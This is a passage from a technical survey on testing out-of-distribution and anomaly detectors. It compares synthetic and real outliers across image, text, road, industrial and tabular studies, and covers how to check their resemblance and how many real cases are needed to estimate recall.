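A random pick would be right one time in ten. Picks based on synthetic outliers were right far more often on birds and flowers, and the wrong picks performed nearly as well as the best choice. On product defects, they were right no more often than chance, and always picking the largest network would have worked at least as well. A blend of two birds differs from a normal photo in its overall shape and markings, as another species does, but a product defect may be only a bent pin on a chip, and real defects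 overlapped with normal images in the networks' features.

The results for birds look even better when averaged over all 200 species. For 42 of the 45 pairs among the ten networks, the order was the same with real and synthetic outliers. But a team usually has a single task, and for a single species, the network picked using synthetic outliers was the right one only about half the time.

Fung and colleagues also tried unrelated photos from a general collection, Tiny-ImageNet, as stand-in outliers. Most of the AUROCs were close to 1.0, and the ranking of the networks had almost no correlation with their ranking on the real outliers. Although these were real photographs, they were too easy to detect to distinguish a good network from a mediocre one. The networks are now dated, and the study reports only AUROC, so even the rankings that matched those on real outliers might not hold for recall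 at a 1% false-positive rate.

### Training on synthetic outliers

Synthetic outliers have worked much better in training than in testing. In the network-traffic data, *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* compared classifiers trained with and without the same random points that had made such a poor test. Without them, AUPR was 0.35 for denial-of-service attacks and 0.18 for probes, which is worse than chance. With them, it rose to 0.79 and 0.65.

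The paper explains this with a medical example. Suppose all the sick patients in the training data have high blood pressure. A classifier trained to separate them from healthy patients may treat very low blood pressure as normal, because it is even further from the sick group than healthy readings are. Random points also cover very low blood pressure, so a classifier trained on them learns to flag it.

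One random point for every 1,000 real examples gave most of the benefit (0.74 and 0.65). With twenty random points for every real example, AUPR on the known kind of attack fell to 0.30, from 0.61 with no random points. Across all five datasets, random points improved the plain classifier on 19 of 24 unknown kinds of outlier, but they improved DeepSAD, a method that learns a compact region around normal data, on only nine.

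Abbas and colleagues trained a detector on outliers written by a larger language model, Llama 3 70B, and tested it on the original datasets. For comparison, they trained the same detector on original outliers, which a team wouldn't normally have. They also tested four scores that need no outliers in training, including the maximum softmax probability. Their FPR95 treats normal text as positive, so it converts to recall at a 5% false-positive rate:

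| Normal text | Outliers | Trained on original outliers | Trained on synthetic outliers | Best score without outlier training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Maths problems | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 100% | 100% | 19% |
| Online comments | Film reviews | 99.9% | 90% | 38% |
| Online comments | ToxiGen (implicit hate speech) | 95% | 87% | 16% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Maths problems | 99.8% | 100% | 76% |
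| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Programming problems | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Exchanges about sex, drugs or weapons | 78% | 44% | 10% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Discriminatory or hateful exchanges | 49% | 34% | 8% |

Synthetic training data worked as well as original data when the outliers were maths and programming problems, which look nothing like an online comment. When the outliers were closer to the normal text, synthetic data did worse by 8 to 34 percentage points. In the last two rows, it still gave about four times the recall of the best score without outlier training.

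These conditions were favourable because the researchers knew which kinds of outlier the test would contain and wrote prompts to match. Some of the benefit carried over to a kind the generator hadn't covered, since a detector trained on synthetic hate speech and synthetic maths problems caught every programming problem at a 5% false-positive rate. The ToxiGen row is weaker evidence about text written by people, because ToxiGen is machine-generated. Every test used original outliers, so these results don't show what recall a test on synthetic outliers would have given.

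### Painted obstacles and real roads

Object detectors used in cars have a different weakness. They draw boxes around familiar things such as cars and pedestrians, but may draw none around an unfamiliar object in the road. Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, asked ChatGPT for objects that would be unusual in a street and used an image generator to add them to street photos. They then trained a detector to find these objects as an extra class and tested it on real photos of unusual objects on roads.

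They compared it with a detector trained only on normal objects and with VOS, which trains on virtual outliers in feature space. The table gives recall, with the number of false boxes in brackets:

| Test set | Normal objects only | VOS | Painted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25% (144) | 3% (17) | 85% (471) |
| RoadAnomaly | 61% (6,772) | 40% (2,359) | 57% (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 29% (3,932) | 17% (921) | 65% (2,565) |

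VOS did badly partly because its outliers only train the network to classify boxes it has already proposed, while painted objects also train it to propose the boxes. Painted objects helped least on RoadAnomaly, where recall was slightly lower than the ordinary detector's, though with less than a fifth as many false boxes. Its photos come from the web and include unfamiliar viewpoints and crowded groups such as flocks of sheep, whereas the training photos had at most three painted objects each.

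These recalls aren't at a fixed false-positive rate, so they can't be compared with the figures for text. Ilyas and colleagues point out that FPR95 and AUROC need separate sets of normal and OOD inputs, but a street photo can contain both. They mainly use average precision, which combines precision and recall over many thresholds and also requires the boxes to be in the right place.

Of the 90 kinds of painted object, 20 also appeared in the test photos, which might have given the detector an unfair advantage. To check, they removed those 20, which lowered one detector's average precision on LostAndFound by 3.6 points, while removing 20 kinds that didn't appear in the tests lowered it by 4.1. The detector therefore seems to have gained more from the variety of objects than from having seen the kinds in the test photos.

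The number of painted objects mattered less. Average precision on RoadObstacle was 12.0 with none, 46.4 with a quarter of them and 48.7 with all of them. Correct labels also mattered. In 1,307 cases the image generator, contrary to its instructions, replaced a car with another car, which would have been labelled an outlier. Restoring the original cars raised average precision on cars from 51.0 to 54.7.

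### Adding a few real examples

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input, to flag conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. Such conversations needn't differ from the language model's training data, so this isn't strictly OOD detection, but it raises the same question about synthetic training data. GPT-4o wrote the probes' training conversations, while five of the six test sets were natural text, such as medical notes and chatbot conversations.

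The probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes conversations, while the best of the language-model monitors, which use much more compute, caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probes couldn't work alone where false positives affect users directly, and suggest using them as a low-compute first filter.

Recall in use could well be lower than 43%, because the researchers removed ambiguous conversations from the test sets and tested the probes only on clear cases. GPT-4o also labeled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing its quirks, although people who checked a sample of the labels mostly agreed with them. The probes also made some simple mistakes. One flagged a message about leaving through an emergency exit to collect a food delivery, but not the same message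 without the word "emergency".

Adding as few as 32 labelled conversations from the same source as the test data clearly improved the probes. With more of these conversations, the probes overtook the best prompted language model. The synthetic data still helped, since a probe trained first on synthetic and then on real conversations did better than one trained only on real ones, even with 256 real conversations. These gains are in AUROC, so they don't show how much the 43% would rise.

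### Why the outcomes differ

These studies differ partly in how much the generator's users knew about the real outliers. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) varied this directly. It trained probes to recognize high-stakes conversations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training data, first from a general description and then with an added paragraph listing the kinds of conversation in the test. With 590 examples, the added paragraph raised AUROC by at most 0.03 for harmful replies and by 0.03 to 0.11 for high-stakes conversations. For instruction-following, it raised AUROC by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generators.

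The results differ across the three tasks because training on one kind of conversation prepares a probe for other kinds better in some tasks than in others. To reach half of their eventual improvement, the probes typically needed 22 synthetic examples for high-stakes conversations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for instruction-following. Within a single kind of conversation, 7 to 11 examples were enough for all three. A probe that has learned to recognize high-stakes medical notes can also recognize high-stakes chatbot conversations. In instruction-following, learning to spot an unjustified refusal helps much less with spotting a reply that contradicts a document the user supplied, so the training data must cover each kind of failure separately.

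Checkervarty measured this by training a probe on one kind of conversation and testing it on the others, first with generated conversations throughout and then with real ones. The median AUROCs were:

| What the probe detects | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Replies that follow instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

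As with the machine faults, the order is the same on synthetic and real outliers, but the synthetic figures are too high. The comparison is less direct here because the training data change along with the test data. With only three items, the order would also match by chance one time in six. The study does not report recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

The inflated figures would lead a team to generate too little data. If a test contains K kinds of conversation and the AUROC in the table is T, Checkervarty estimates that a mixed training set must be larger than a set of one kind by a factor of

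1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T).

Instruction-following has six kinds. The generated conversations give T = 0.80 and a factor of 3, while the real ones give T = 0.59 and a factor of 5.1. The measured factor was about 5 in both cases. Instruction-following is correctly estimated to need the most data when the generated conversations are used, but the estimated amount is too low.

Adding more synthetic data did not fully close the performance gap with real data. When Checkervarty trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation, those trained on synthetic examples levelled off at an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.96, while those trained on real examples reached at least 0.99.

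How well synthetic outliers work for training also depends on how far the real outliers are from normal data. Almost any boundary around ordinary comments will exclude a maths problem, so crude synthetic examples are good enough for training, though they would make too easy a test. When real outliers are close to normal data, the synthetic ones have to differ from normal data in the same way, which is hard to arrange for a small defect. In the factory-container study, for example, the synthetic defects changed the features in a different direction from the real ones.

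A test on synthetic outliers can rank detectors correctly even when its estimates of recall are badly wrong. Suppose synthetic outliers raise detector A's average score by 4 standard deviations and detector B's by 3.5. At a 1% false-positive rate, their recalls are 95% and 88%. If real outliers raise the scores by only 2 and 1.5 standard deviations, recall falls to 37% and 20%, but A is still the right choice. If A's lead comes partly from detecting traces left by the generator, however, real outliers might raise A's score by 2 and B's by 2.5. Recall is then 37% for A and 57% for B, and the team has chosen the wrong detector. The synthetic scores are identical in both cases, so the team needs other evidence about how its synthetic outliers compare with real ones.

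## Checking whether synthetic outliers resemble real ones

A team that has some real outliers can compare its synthetic ones with them. The two sets need to match in the features the detector responds to, which may not be the ones a person would notice. A synthetic image made to imitate a new scanner's output can look right to a radiologist but have the wrong grain. If the detector responds mainly to grain, recall on such images is a poor guide to recall on real ones.

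In *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues make a similar argument about simulated images used to test driving systems. In one example, a network steers 20 degrees left for both a real street image and its simulated copy, but it reacts to a pedestrian in the real image and a road sign in the copy. Comparing outputs would miss this, and comparing pixels isn't enough either, because a difference too small to see can change the output. *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) proves that close pixels guarantee close outputs if the network is robust to changes of that size, but many networks aren't. Safaei and colleagues instead look for the smallest part of each image that would have to change to alter the output, and compare these parts. Across three driving tasks, agreement between outputs was only weakly related to agreement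 between these parts (rank correlations from −0.21 to 0.13).

Recall depends only on an OOD detector's scores, so synthetic outliers that score the same as real ones give the right recall, even if they score high for different reasons. This holds only until the detector changes. For example, synthetic scanner images might score high because they lack the normal archive's compression pattern, while real ones score equally high because of their contrast. If the team then retrains the detector to ignore compression, recall will fall on the synthetic images but not on the real ones.

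Real outliers also differ from one another, so every check needs a baseline comparing real outliers with each other. The team can split its real outliers into two halves and run the check on them, then run it again on one half and an equal number of synthetic outliers. A random split shows how large a difference chance alone produces. A split by source, such as one scanner model against another, shows how much real outliers vary between sources, and is the better baseline if future outliers will come from a new source.

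Safaei and colleagues suggest a baseline of this kind, setting the largest acceptable difference at the 95th percentile of the distances between matched real images. In their experiments, though, they took the percentile from pairs of one real and one simulated image, so 95% of those pairs were bound to pass. A limit set this way can show that new simulated images are about as far from real ones as the earlier simulated images were, but not that either set is close to real images.

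### Scores near the threshold

The most direct check is to score the synthetic and real outliers with the frozen detector and compare the shares above the threshold. Comparing average scores isn't enough. In the severity example, the real outliers' scores average 2 and the detector catches 37% of them. If half of the synthetic outliers' scores averaged 0 and the other half averaged 4, the overall average would also be 2, but the detector would catch 48%.

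The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares the whole score distributions of the synthetic and real outliers. For any given score, some share of each set lies above it, and the statistic is the largest gap between those two shares at any score. Recall is the share above the detection threshold, so if the largest gap is 5 percentage points, recall on the two sets can't differ by more than 5 points, whatever the threshold.

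The usual significance test based on this statistic can't establish that the gap is small, because with few examples it will often fail to detect a difference. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for software that spots citations invented by language models, compared synthetic examples with real ones on title length, number of authors and year. The test found no significant difference for six of nine kinds of invented citation. But the benchmark has only 108 real examples, or at most 12 per kind on average, and with 12 examples the gap has to reach nearly 40 points to be significant. The paper acknowledges that such a test can't distinguish similarity from a lack of data. The comparison also used surface features of the citations, which may not be what the software responds to.

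*HALLMARK* calls for an equivalence test instead. The team chooses the largest difference it would accept, such as 5 points, and treats the two sets as equivalent only if the data rule out a larger one. This test requires many real outliers, and a team that has them can measure recall on them directly. Synthetic outliers are then useful mainly for questions that would split the real ones into groups that are too small, such as how recall changes with image quality.

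### Telling the two sets apart with a classifier

A classifier trained to tell real examples from synthetic ones can find differences that nobody thought to measure. *State Machine Guided Multi-Relational Synthetic Data from Logs for Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes labeling real records of computer activity 1 and synthetic ones 0, training a classifier on part of the data, and using it to score the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 on the held-out records means that the classifier can't tell the two sets apart.

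The result depends on the classifier's inputs. If it is trained on the original image files, it might reach an AUROC of 1 from the compression pattern alone, even if compression doesn't affect the detector. Training it on the detector's features, or only on the scores, avoids this problem. An AUROC near 0.5 can also be misleading, because the classifier may have been too simple or trained on too few real outliers.

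Synthetic outliers can give a badly wrong estimate of recall even when the AUROC for separating them from real outliers is fairly low. Suppose a classifier that sees only the detector's scores separates the two with an AUROC of 0.60. Suppose also that scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for in-distribution inputs and 2 for real outliers. The synthetic outliers' scores could then average about 2.36. At a 1% false-positive rate, recall would be 51% on the synthetic outliers and 37% on the real ones.

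The baseline matters because real outliers from two hospitals may also be easy to tell apart. If a classifier separates them with an AUROC of 0.70, the same value for synthetic against real outliers is within the ordinary variation between hospitals. The difference between synthetic and real outliers may still matter, since it could affect the detector's scores differently than the difference between hospitals does.

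A team can check whether traces of the generator affect the detector without any real outliers. It runs normal images through the generator without adding anything abnormal, then counts how many the detector flags. If the detector flags 1% of ordinary images and 20% of these, the generator's traces alone are raising the scores. *Knowledge-based anomaly detection for identifying network-induced shape artifacts* (2025) shows that generated medical images can contain such traces. The researchers measured how the direction of anatomical outlines changes along their length in real mammograms, and trained an anomaly detector on those measurements. It found distorted shapes in synthetic mammograms from two generators. An out-of-distribution detector could flag such an image for its distorted outline, regardless of the abnormality the generator was supposed to add.

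### Real outliers with no synthetic neighbour

A generator might produce convincing limb X-rays but nothing that resembles an image from a new scanner. To find such gaps, the team can use the detector's features to measure the distance from each real outlier to the nearest synthetic one, and count the real outlier as covered if that distance is below a limit. To set the limit, the team splits the real outliers in half as a baseline, measures the distance from each outlier in one half to the nearest in the other, and picks the value that covers, say, 90% of them. If an equal number of synthetic outliers covers only 40%, the synthetic set fails to represent many of the real outliers. Looking at the uncovered ones should show which kinds the generator lacks.

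*CAVE* (2025), a collection of real photos that contain something odd, suggests which kinds of outliers synthetic collections may miss. People who build synthetic collections usually alter an ordinary scene according to a template, for example by changing an object's colour or swapping one animal for another. The real photos contained more varied oddities, including some that no template covered. Most of the synthetic collections, for instance, have no errors in written text.

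A generator can achieve high coverage by scattering outliers everywhere. The random points in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* spread across the whole plot of the data, and only some were near the real outliers. The team should therefore also count how many synthetic outliers have a real neighbour. Neither this count nor coverage shows whether the different kinds of outlier occur in the right proportions, since one synthetic outlier can cover any number of real ones near it.

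Researchers often judge by eye how much synthetic outliers overlap with real ones. *Synthesis4AD* plots its synthetic defects alongside real defects and synthetic ones from two competing methods, and reports that its own overlap most with the real ones. A plot like this can reveal a cluster of real defects that the synthetic ones miss, but it doesn't give a number to compare with a baseline.

### Correlated results

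If a team has several kinds of real outlier and a synthetic version of each, it can check whether the same kinds are hard to detect in both sets, as Purohit and colleagues did with machine faults. It can also check whether several detectors rank in the same order on both sets. A high correlation in either check shows only that the results rise and fall together. The results on synthetic outliers can still all be too high, as they were for the GPT-4 machine faults. The team can compare the correlation with one between two halves of the real outliers, since small samples keep even that below 1.

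An older study of tabular data shows how hard these correlations can be to interpret. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023), in *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection*, used 26 standard datasets with labelled anomalies and also made four synthetic kinds:

- Local anomalies come from widening the spread of each cluster of normal records.
- Cluster anomalies come from moving the centres of the clusters.
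- Global anomalies are random points.
- Dependency anomalies have ordinary values in each column but break the relations between columns.

On the Letter dataset, a nearest-neighbour detector's results on the labelled anomalies correlated at 0.84 with its results on synthetic local anomalies, 0.49 with global ones and 0.94 with dependency ones. Mai and colleagues concluded that the labelled anomalies were a mixture of kinds. That may be right, but the correlations don't show how much of each kind the mixture contains. Results on a single kind of real anomaly could also correlate with results on several synthetic kinds, simply because all of these anomalies are far from normal records.

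Which method looked best also depended on the kind of synthetic anomaly. Mai and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour detector on the original columns and on features from neural networks trained in various ways. None of the networks improved on the original columns for labelled anomalies, but those trained to recognize altered copies of the same record did for local and cluster anomalies. A team that tested only on these two synthetic kinds would have picked a network that did worse than the original columns on labelled anomalies. The networks' ranking on global anomalies was the closest to their ranking on labelled anomalies, although on Letter this correlation was the weakest of the three.

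### Blind review by experts

An expert can spot a synthetic defect that could never occur, or a supposed outlier that is really normal. In a blind review, the team mixes real and synthetic outliers and asks experts which ones are artificial. The baseline is the share of real outliers experts wrongly call artificial. If radiologists call 35% of synthetic outliers artificial but also 30% of real ones, they can barely tell the two apart. The detector might still respond to a difference that people are bad at noticing, such as a slight change in image grain. Experts also can't review outliers that exist only as features inside a network.

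Hu, Borsatti and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, tested how realistic generated product defects look to people. They showed 31 participants pairs of photos from different sources without naming the sources, and asked which photo looked more realistic. They also trained a network on each generator's defects and tested it on real ones from two benchmarks, MVTec AD and VisA:

| Source of defects | Comparisons won | AUROC on MVTec AD | AUROC on VisA |
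|---|---|---|---|
| Real photos | 73.8% | – | – |
| MIRAGE | 67.2% | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| AnomalyAny | 59.2% | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| RealNet | 33.7% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| GLASS | 14.4% | 0.76 | 0.67 |

The most realistic generator also gave the best training data, but the second most realistic gave the worst. Hu and colleagues trained the network on outlines of the defects as well as the photos, so inaccurate outlines could be part of the reason. The win rates cover comparisons with every other source, so they don't show how often people could pick out the real photo when shown one real and one generated.

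Automatic measures of image quality don't seem to be a good substitute. *ASBench* (2025) used six standard measures to score synthetic defects from 12 generators across five datasets of factory photos. The scores mostly correlated weakly with the performance of detectors trained on those defects.

### The angle between synthetic and real defects

*Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, the November 2026 study of reusable factory containers, measured how closely synthetic defects resembled real ones in the features that a classifier used. The researchers had 3,085 photos, 1,156 of which showed containers with real defects. They made synthetic defects by blending irregular patches of texture into photos of undamaged containers. Most patches were on the container itself and about as large as real defects.

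They then computed two averages. The first, d_real, is the average feature list of photos with real defects minus the average for undamaged containers. The second, d_syn, is the average change in features when they added a synthetic defect to a photo. The angle between them is

θ = arccos( d_syn · d_real / (‖d_syn‖ ‖d_real‖) ).

Suppose there are only two features, and real defects change them by 3 and 4 on average, while synthetic defects change them by 4 and 3. The formula gives an angle of arccos(24/25), or about 16°. If the synthetic defects changed them by 4 and −3 instead, the angle would be 90°, which means the two changes are unrelated.

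The study compared the containers with the textures and objects in MVTec AD. For each group, it trained a classifier on normal photos and synthetic defects only, then tested it on real defects. The last column gives the result with 10% of the real defects available for training:

| Photos | Angle between synthetic and real | Angle between two halves of the real defects | AUROC, synthetic only | AUROC, 10% of real defects |
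|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers | 73° | 23° | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Benchmark objects | 65° | about 37° | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Benchmark textures | 42° | about 15° | 0.995 | 0.994 |

The classifier trained on synthetic defects did worse on groups with larger angles. When trained with some real defects, it did about as well on the containers as on the benchmark objects, so the containers weren't simply a harder task. But three groups would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and the groups differ in other ways. For example, the containers are reused, so even undamaged ones are worn and discoloured. The paper presents the angle only as a possible explanation.

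The benchmark objects' angle of 65° is close to the containers' 73°, but the objects' real defects also differ more from one another. The angle exceeds its baseline by 28° for objects, 27° for textures and 50° for containers. This matches the harm from having no real defects, which was large only for containers. But subtracting the baseline is a rough correction. If the objects' 37° between halves came only from having few real defects, it would explain only about 2° of the 65°, because random errors spread over many features barely tilt the average towards or away from the synthetic direction. Three groups aren't enough to show whether the angle or its excess over the baseline predicts this harm better.

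The angle also doesn't measure severity, since doubling every synthetic change leaves it the same. Defects that change the features in opposite directions can cancel out in the average, so computing a separate angle for each kind of defect would be safer.

The study provides only indirect evidence about tests of recall, because it used synthetic defects for training and real ones for testing. A large angle suggests that a test on the synthetic defects would measure the wrong thing, but it doesn't show whether the test would overstate or understate recall. Even in training, the effect depended on the method. A classifier trained on one common type of synthetic defect had an AUROC of 0.65 on the containers, while three methods that use the same type of noise while learning what normal photos look like reached between 0.87 and 0.90. The paper concludes that, for these three methods, synthetic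 defects apparently need only differ from normal photos. None of its generators produced defects close to real ones, so it couldn't test whether greater realism would help.

### Training results as a measure of realism

Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*, had earlier used training results to measure how realistic synthetic outliers are. For each of 19 tables of data, they set aside 30% of the records, replaced the outliers in the other 70% with synthetic ones, and trained a classifier to separate outliers from normal records. They then tested the classifier on the 30% they had set aside. The less accuracy it lost compared with training on real outliers, the more realistic they considered the synthetic ones. They measured accuracy with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true labels and 0 for agreement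 no better than chance.

When Steinbuss and Böhm replaced only the normal records with ones generated by a statistical model fitted to the real data, the median loss was close to zero. Replacing the outliers caused a much larger loss. They had expected this, because they designed their outliers to deviate from normal data in known ways, not to copy real outliers. Random points caused the smallest loss, perhaps because a classifier trained on them learns a boundary around the normal data.

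In a comparison where the normal records were also synthetic, every detector that Steinbuss and Böhm tried did better, on average, on those same random points than on real outliers, although the detectors ranked in a similar order. The outliers that seemed most realistic when used for training would therefore still have exaggerated performance when used for testing. Steinbuss and Böhm also point out that their measure is uninformative if a classifier does badly even with real outliers, because switching to synthetic ones can then reduce its accuracy only slightly.

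In *Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, the synthetic anomalies lie in different regions from the real ones. Adding them to training still raised AUROC on all five networks of accounts or reviews, for example from 0.937 to 0.969 for fake reviewers on Amazon and from 0.919 to 0.932 for financial fraud. The model also trained on 30 labelled real anomalies.

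The paper's plot of these regions probably exaggerates the separation. It shows features from a warm-up phase in which the model was trained to recognize each kind of synthetic outlier separately, which would push the kinds apart however realistic they were. The plot also uses t-SNE, which reduces many features to two dimensions and can distort the distances between groups. A team using a different detector would have to repeat the comparison with that detector's features.

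### Outliers that haven't arrived yet

All of these checks use outliers that a team already has, and future outliers may be different. Partly for this reason, the method in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* doesn't try to make synthetic anomalies resemble real ones. As explained in the paper, if developers knew what the unknown anomalies looked like, they could train an ordinary classifier to recognize them.

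If the X-ray company's generator fails the check because it can't imitate the side-on X-rays that arrive every week, there is little reason to trust its imitation of a scanner nobody has seen. The company can also test how well a pass holds for new outliers. It could build the generator with outliers that arrived before June and check it against later ones, or leave out one kind entirely and see whether the synthetic outliers cover it. The check has to use different outliers from those used to tune the generator, or the generator may pass by copying them.

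Sometimes a team deliberately makes outliers unlike any it has received, such as images with more noise than any current scanner produces. Safaei and colleagues note that close agreement with real images isn't necessarily desirable in this kind of stress test. The results can show the noise level at which the detector starts to fail, but the team can't use them to estimate overall recall because nobody knows how often such images will arrive.

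Passing the score check supports the claim that the detector's recall on the synthetic outliers is close to its recall on real outliers like those already collected. The two could still differ by an amount too small for the check to rule out. Applying the claim to next year's outliers requires assuming that they will come from similar sources in similar proportions. The claim also applies only to the detector that the team checked, so the team needs to repeat the check after retraining it.

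## Measuring recall with real or held-out outliers

A team that has real outliers can measure recall on them instead of on synthetic ones. If it has none, it can hold back some real data during development and treat it as the outliers. Either way, the result depends on which cases the team has, how many there are, and whether they really are outliers.

### What counts as a case

The X-ray company might want to catch unfamiliar images or its classifier's mistakes, and the two overlap only partly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every outlier and no normal input, and measured how many of a classifier's errors it caught. They ran 54 tests, combining 27 sets of outliers with two kinds of network. When the outliers belonged to new classes, the classifier was wrong on all of them, so every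 flag caught an error. But in the median test the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors, because the classifier also makes mistakes on normal images.

It did worse on altered and adversarial images, where it also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening photos lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that flagged all the brightened photos would reject about four correct answers for every error.

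The share of errors missed also depends on how common outliers are. Suppose the company's classifier is wrong on 5% of normal images and on all of the 100 outliers that arrive each day. It makes 4,995 errors on normal images, so a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of 5,095 errors, or 2%. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should test monitors on the classifier's errors instead of on outliers. When they did this, the ranking of six detectors changed. A company that wants to know about new scanners still needs to measure recall on outliers, but it shouldn't present that figure as the share of errors caught.

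The team also has to choose the unit it counts. *RAPT* (2026), which describes a detector for humanoid robots, sets a false-positive rate of 0.5% per episode, although the robot's controller runs 50 times a second. A rate of 0.5% per step would produce about 15 false alarms a minute. Similarly, if a patient has four X-rays from a new scanner and the detector flags one, recall is 25% per image but 100% per patient. Counting patients makes sense if one flag is enough to make someone look at all four images, but then the company must count false positives per patient too.

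### How many cases are enough

If a detector catches 15 of 30 outliers, the measured recall is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 31% to 69%. The table gives exact binomial intervals for some other results:

| Outliers caught | Measured recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 31% to 69% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 45% to 55% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% |
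| 95 of 100 | 95% | 89% to 98% |

To show with one-sided 95% confidence that recall is above 95%, a team needs at least 59 outliers, and the detector must catch all of them. The same calculation gave 59 categories for a false-positive rate below 5%. If the detector misses one outlier, the team needs 93 in total, and if it misses two, the team needs 124. Even a detector with a true recall of 98% would catch all 59 only about 30% of the time, so a team that expects a few misses should collect more outliers from the start.

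Like the calibration ranges, these intervals assume independent cases. Thirty images from one new scanner count as little more than one case when the claim is about scanners in general.

### Withholding whole categories

Suppose the company trained its system on images from two makers' scanners. It can retrain the classifier and the detector on the first maker's images alone, set the threshold on those images, and treat the second maker's images as outliers. This gives it thousands of real images from an unfamiliar scanner with no extra labelling. It can then swap the makers and repeat the test.

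The main drawback is having to retrain the detector. The test also measures a different detector from the one in use, because the one in use has seen both makers and may respond differently to a third. Two makers also give only two results, however many images there are. If recall were 70% with one maker held out and 20% with the other, the company would mainly learn that recall varies a lot between scanners.

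The withheld category has to stay out of tuning as well as training. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a procedure called OD-test to enforce this. It uses three datasets:

1. The first supplies the normal data.
2. The second supplies outliers for training the detector or choosing its threshold.
3. The third supplies outliers for the final test, and the detector never sees them before then.

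They averaged each method's results over 308 combinations of three datasets, which ranged from handwritten digits to photographs. For comparison, they also ran the usual test, which uses the same outlier set for tuning and testing, on 46 pairs. An ordinary classifier trained to separate normal images from outliers was almost perfect on new images from the two sets it had trained on, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third set. Even the best methods had average accuracies between 60% and 78% on the larger and more varied photographs.

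Half the images in each test were outliers, so accuracy was the average of recall and the share of normal images accepted. An accuracy of 68% could mean a recall of 37% at a 1% false-positive rate, or 56% at a 20% rate. The networks are long out of date, so the percentages are of historical interest, but the reason for using a third dataset still applies, because a detector with many adjustable parts can learn little beyond what one set of outliers looks like.

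More recent detectors can fail even more badly when the type of image changes. *SABRE* (2026) reports that MCM, which compares images with the names of known classes, scored 97.7 on nature photos from iNaturalist but 31.2 on tissue images. Softmax probability fell from 87.9 to 29.9. A score of 50 is chance, so these low scores mean that both detectors rated normal tissue as more unusual than the outliers. Mahalanobis distance still worked on tissue, and the best detector was different in each domain. A medical company therefore learns little from recall on withheld categories of everyday photos, and should withhold categories of its own images.

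### When the outliers aren't outliers

Real photographs can be mislabelled as outliers too. *In or Out?* examined 400 random images from each of the outlier sets that researchers commonly used with ImageNet-1K, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. Objects from those classes appeared in 59.5% of the images sampled from the Places set and 57.0% of those from the Species set.

Some whole categories overlapped with ImageNet-1K classes. Places, for example, had a category for hayfields, and ImageNet-1K has a class for hay. Other images happened to include an object from an ImageNet-1K class, such as oranges behind a flying fox. Some sets were much cleaner, including one of iNaturalist plants, where the figure was 2.5%.

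Like mislabelled synthetic outliers, these images lower the measured recall. A detector that caught every true outlier in Places and flagged the other images at a 5% false-positive rate would have a measured recall of 43%. The drop is larger for better classifiers, because they recognize the oranges and give the image a normal score. When the researchers removed the mislabelled images from Species, the share of outliers missed fell by 25.6 percentage points for softmax probability and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance.

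They then built a cleaner test set called NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. They researched each class and inspected every image themselves, dropping any whose status was unclear. The labels are therefore trustworthy, but the test may be somewhat easier than real use, where unclear images keep arriving. NINCO is still in use, and *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls it a reliable benchmark. That paper also describes ImageNet-OOD, a larger hand-checked set with 31,807 images in 637 classes.

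Recall varied widely between classes of outliers. The detector that performed best on average used Mahalanobis distance with a vision transformer, a common type of image network. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught only 2% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier labeled as sea lions, and 16% of doughnuts, which the classifier labeled as bagels. An average over 64 classes hides such failures, so the researchers recommend publishing the result for each class.

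The same paper also tests detectors on 17 sets of very simple synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, which a broken or covered camera might produce. A detector fails a test if it misses more than 10% of the images in that set. Several methods that did well on photographs failed badly on these sets. ViM, used with the same transformer, caught every black image but no white ones, and Mahalanobis distance with another network missed every black, white and grey image. Easy synthetic outliers are useful here because failing on them reveals a real weakness, though passing gives almost no information about recall on fur seals.

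### Seven withheld kinds of language-model failure

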